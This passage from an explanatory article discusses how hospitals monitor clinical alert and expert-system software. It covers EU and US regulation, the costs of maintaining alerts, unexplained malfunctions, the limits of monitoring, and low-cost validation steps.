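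General laws cover expert systems less consistently. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers of systems it classes as high-risk to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. Organisations using these systems have to monitor them and report risks. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them by more than a year. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, but includes those that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. The Act may therefore not cover a simple hospital alert, though it could cover a program like MYCIN.

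In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. One condition is that the software lets health professionals review the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. The exemption makes sense if professionals check the advice, but experiments on automation bias suggest that they often don't. Checking the advice also can't help when the software fails to give an alert.

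### The price, and what it buys

Khan and Schnipper cite a study in which 94 new drug alerts cost US$252 to US$518 each to create, and 10–20% of that each year to maintain. At those prices, maintaining 200 alerts would cost about US$5,000 to US$21,000 a year. More complicated rules would cost more, and the figure may not cover the charts, the sample reviews or the investigation of false alarms. According to Wright and colleagues' panel, the most robust processes also require a data warehouse, a separate store of records that staff can analyse.

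Neglected alerts cost money too. Another study that Khan and Schnipper cite found that each month, interruptive alerts at a large American health system appeared about 53,000 times and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is less than five seconds per alert, but about 850 hours a year. If a review let the health system withdraw a third of the alerts, and these took up a third of the time, it would save more than 280 hours a year. At US$75 an hour, that is about US$21,000, enough to maintain the 200 alerts at the higher price.

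Expert time is harder to buy than software. Kassakian and colleagues couldn't explain nine of their 21 suspicious alerts even after consulting analysts, pharmacists and departments, and they judged that a full investigation would take too many resources. The Mayo Clinic saved time by showing its expert panel all the most overridden alerts in one session. The panel couldn't explain every alert, but it identified which ones needed a closer look, so the team could limit its interviews to those.

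Some harm takes so long to appear that monitoring won't catch it in time. If drug A damages the kidneys over several months, hundreds of patients may have received it before anyone sees a pattern. A hospital can reduce the delay by watching for an earlier sign, such as a rise in the drug's level in the blood. Many rules have no such sign, so the hospital has to rely on experts to judge the advice, and they may share the rule's mistake.

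Monitoring can also make people overconfident. A manager who sees a year of steady charts may conclude that the alerts are correct, but the charts show only that the alerts have behaved consistently. It would be better to label the charts "no change detected" than to give each alert a green tick, and to list beside the charts the faults that they can't reveal.

There is little direct evidence that monitoring improves patients' health. Kassakian and colleagues found unnoticed malfunctions, and Al Wahsh and colleagues found alerts that mostly annoyed people, but neither group measured whether patients did better afterwards. The argument for monitoring is that a reminder can't help a patient if it never appears, and hospitals without monitoring have repeatedly failed to notice missing reminders.

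The least expensive parts of ongoing validation are worth doing for almost any tool. Naming an owner takes little effort, a computer can count alerts and flag sudden changes, and testing the tool on an invented patient takes minutes. Regular expert review costs far more, so it should go first to tools that act without a human decision and to those whose mistakes could do serious harm before anybody notices. If an organisation can't provide even an owner and a monthly alert count for a rule, it should consider whether to keep the rule.
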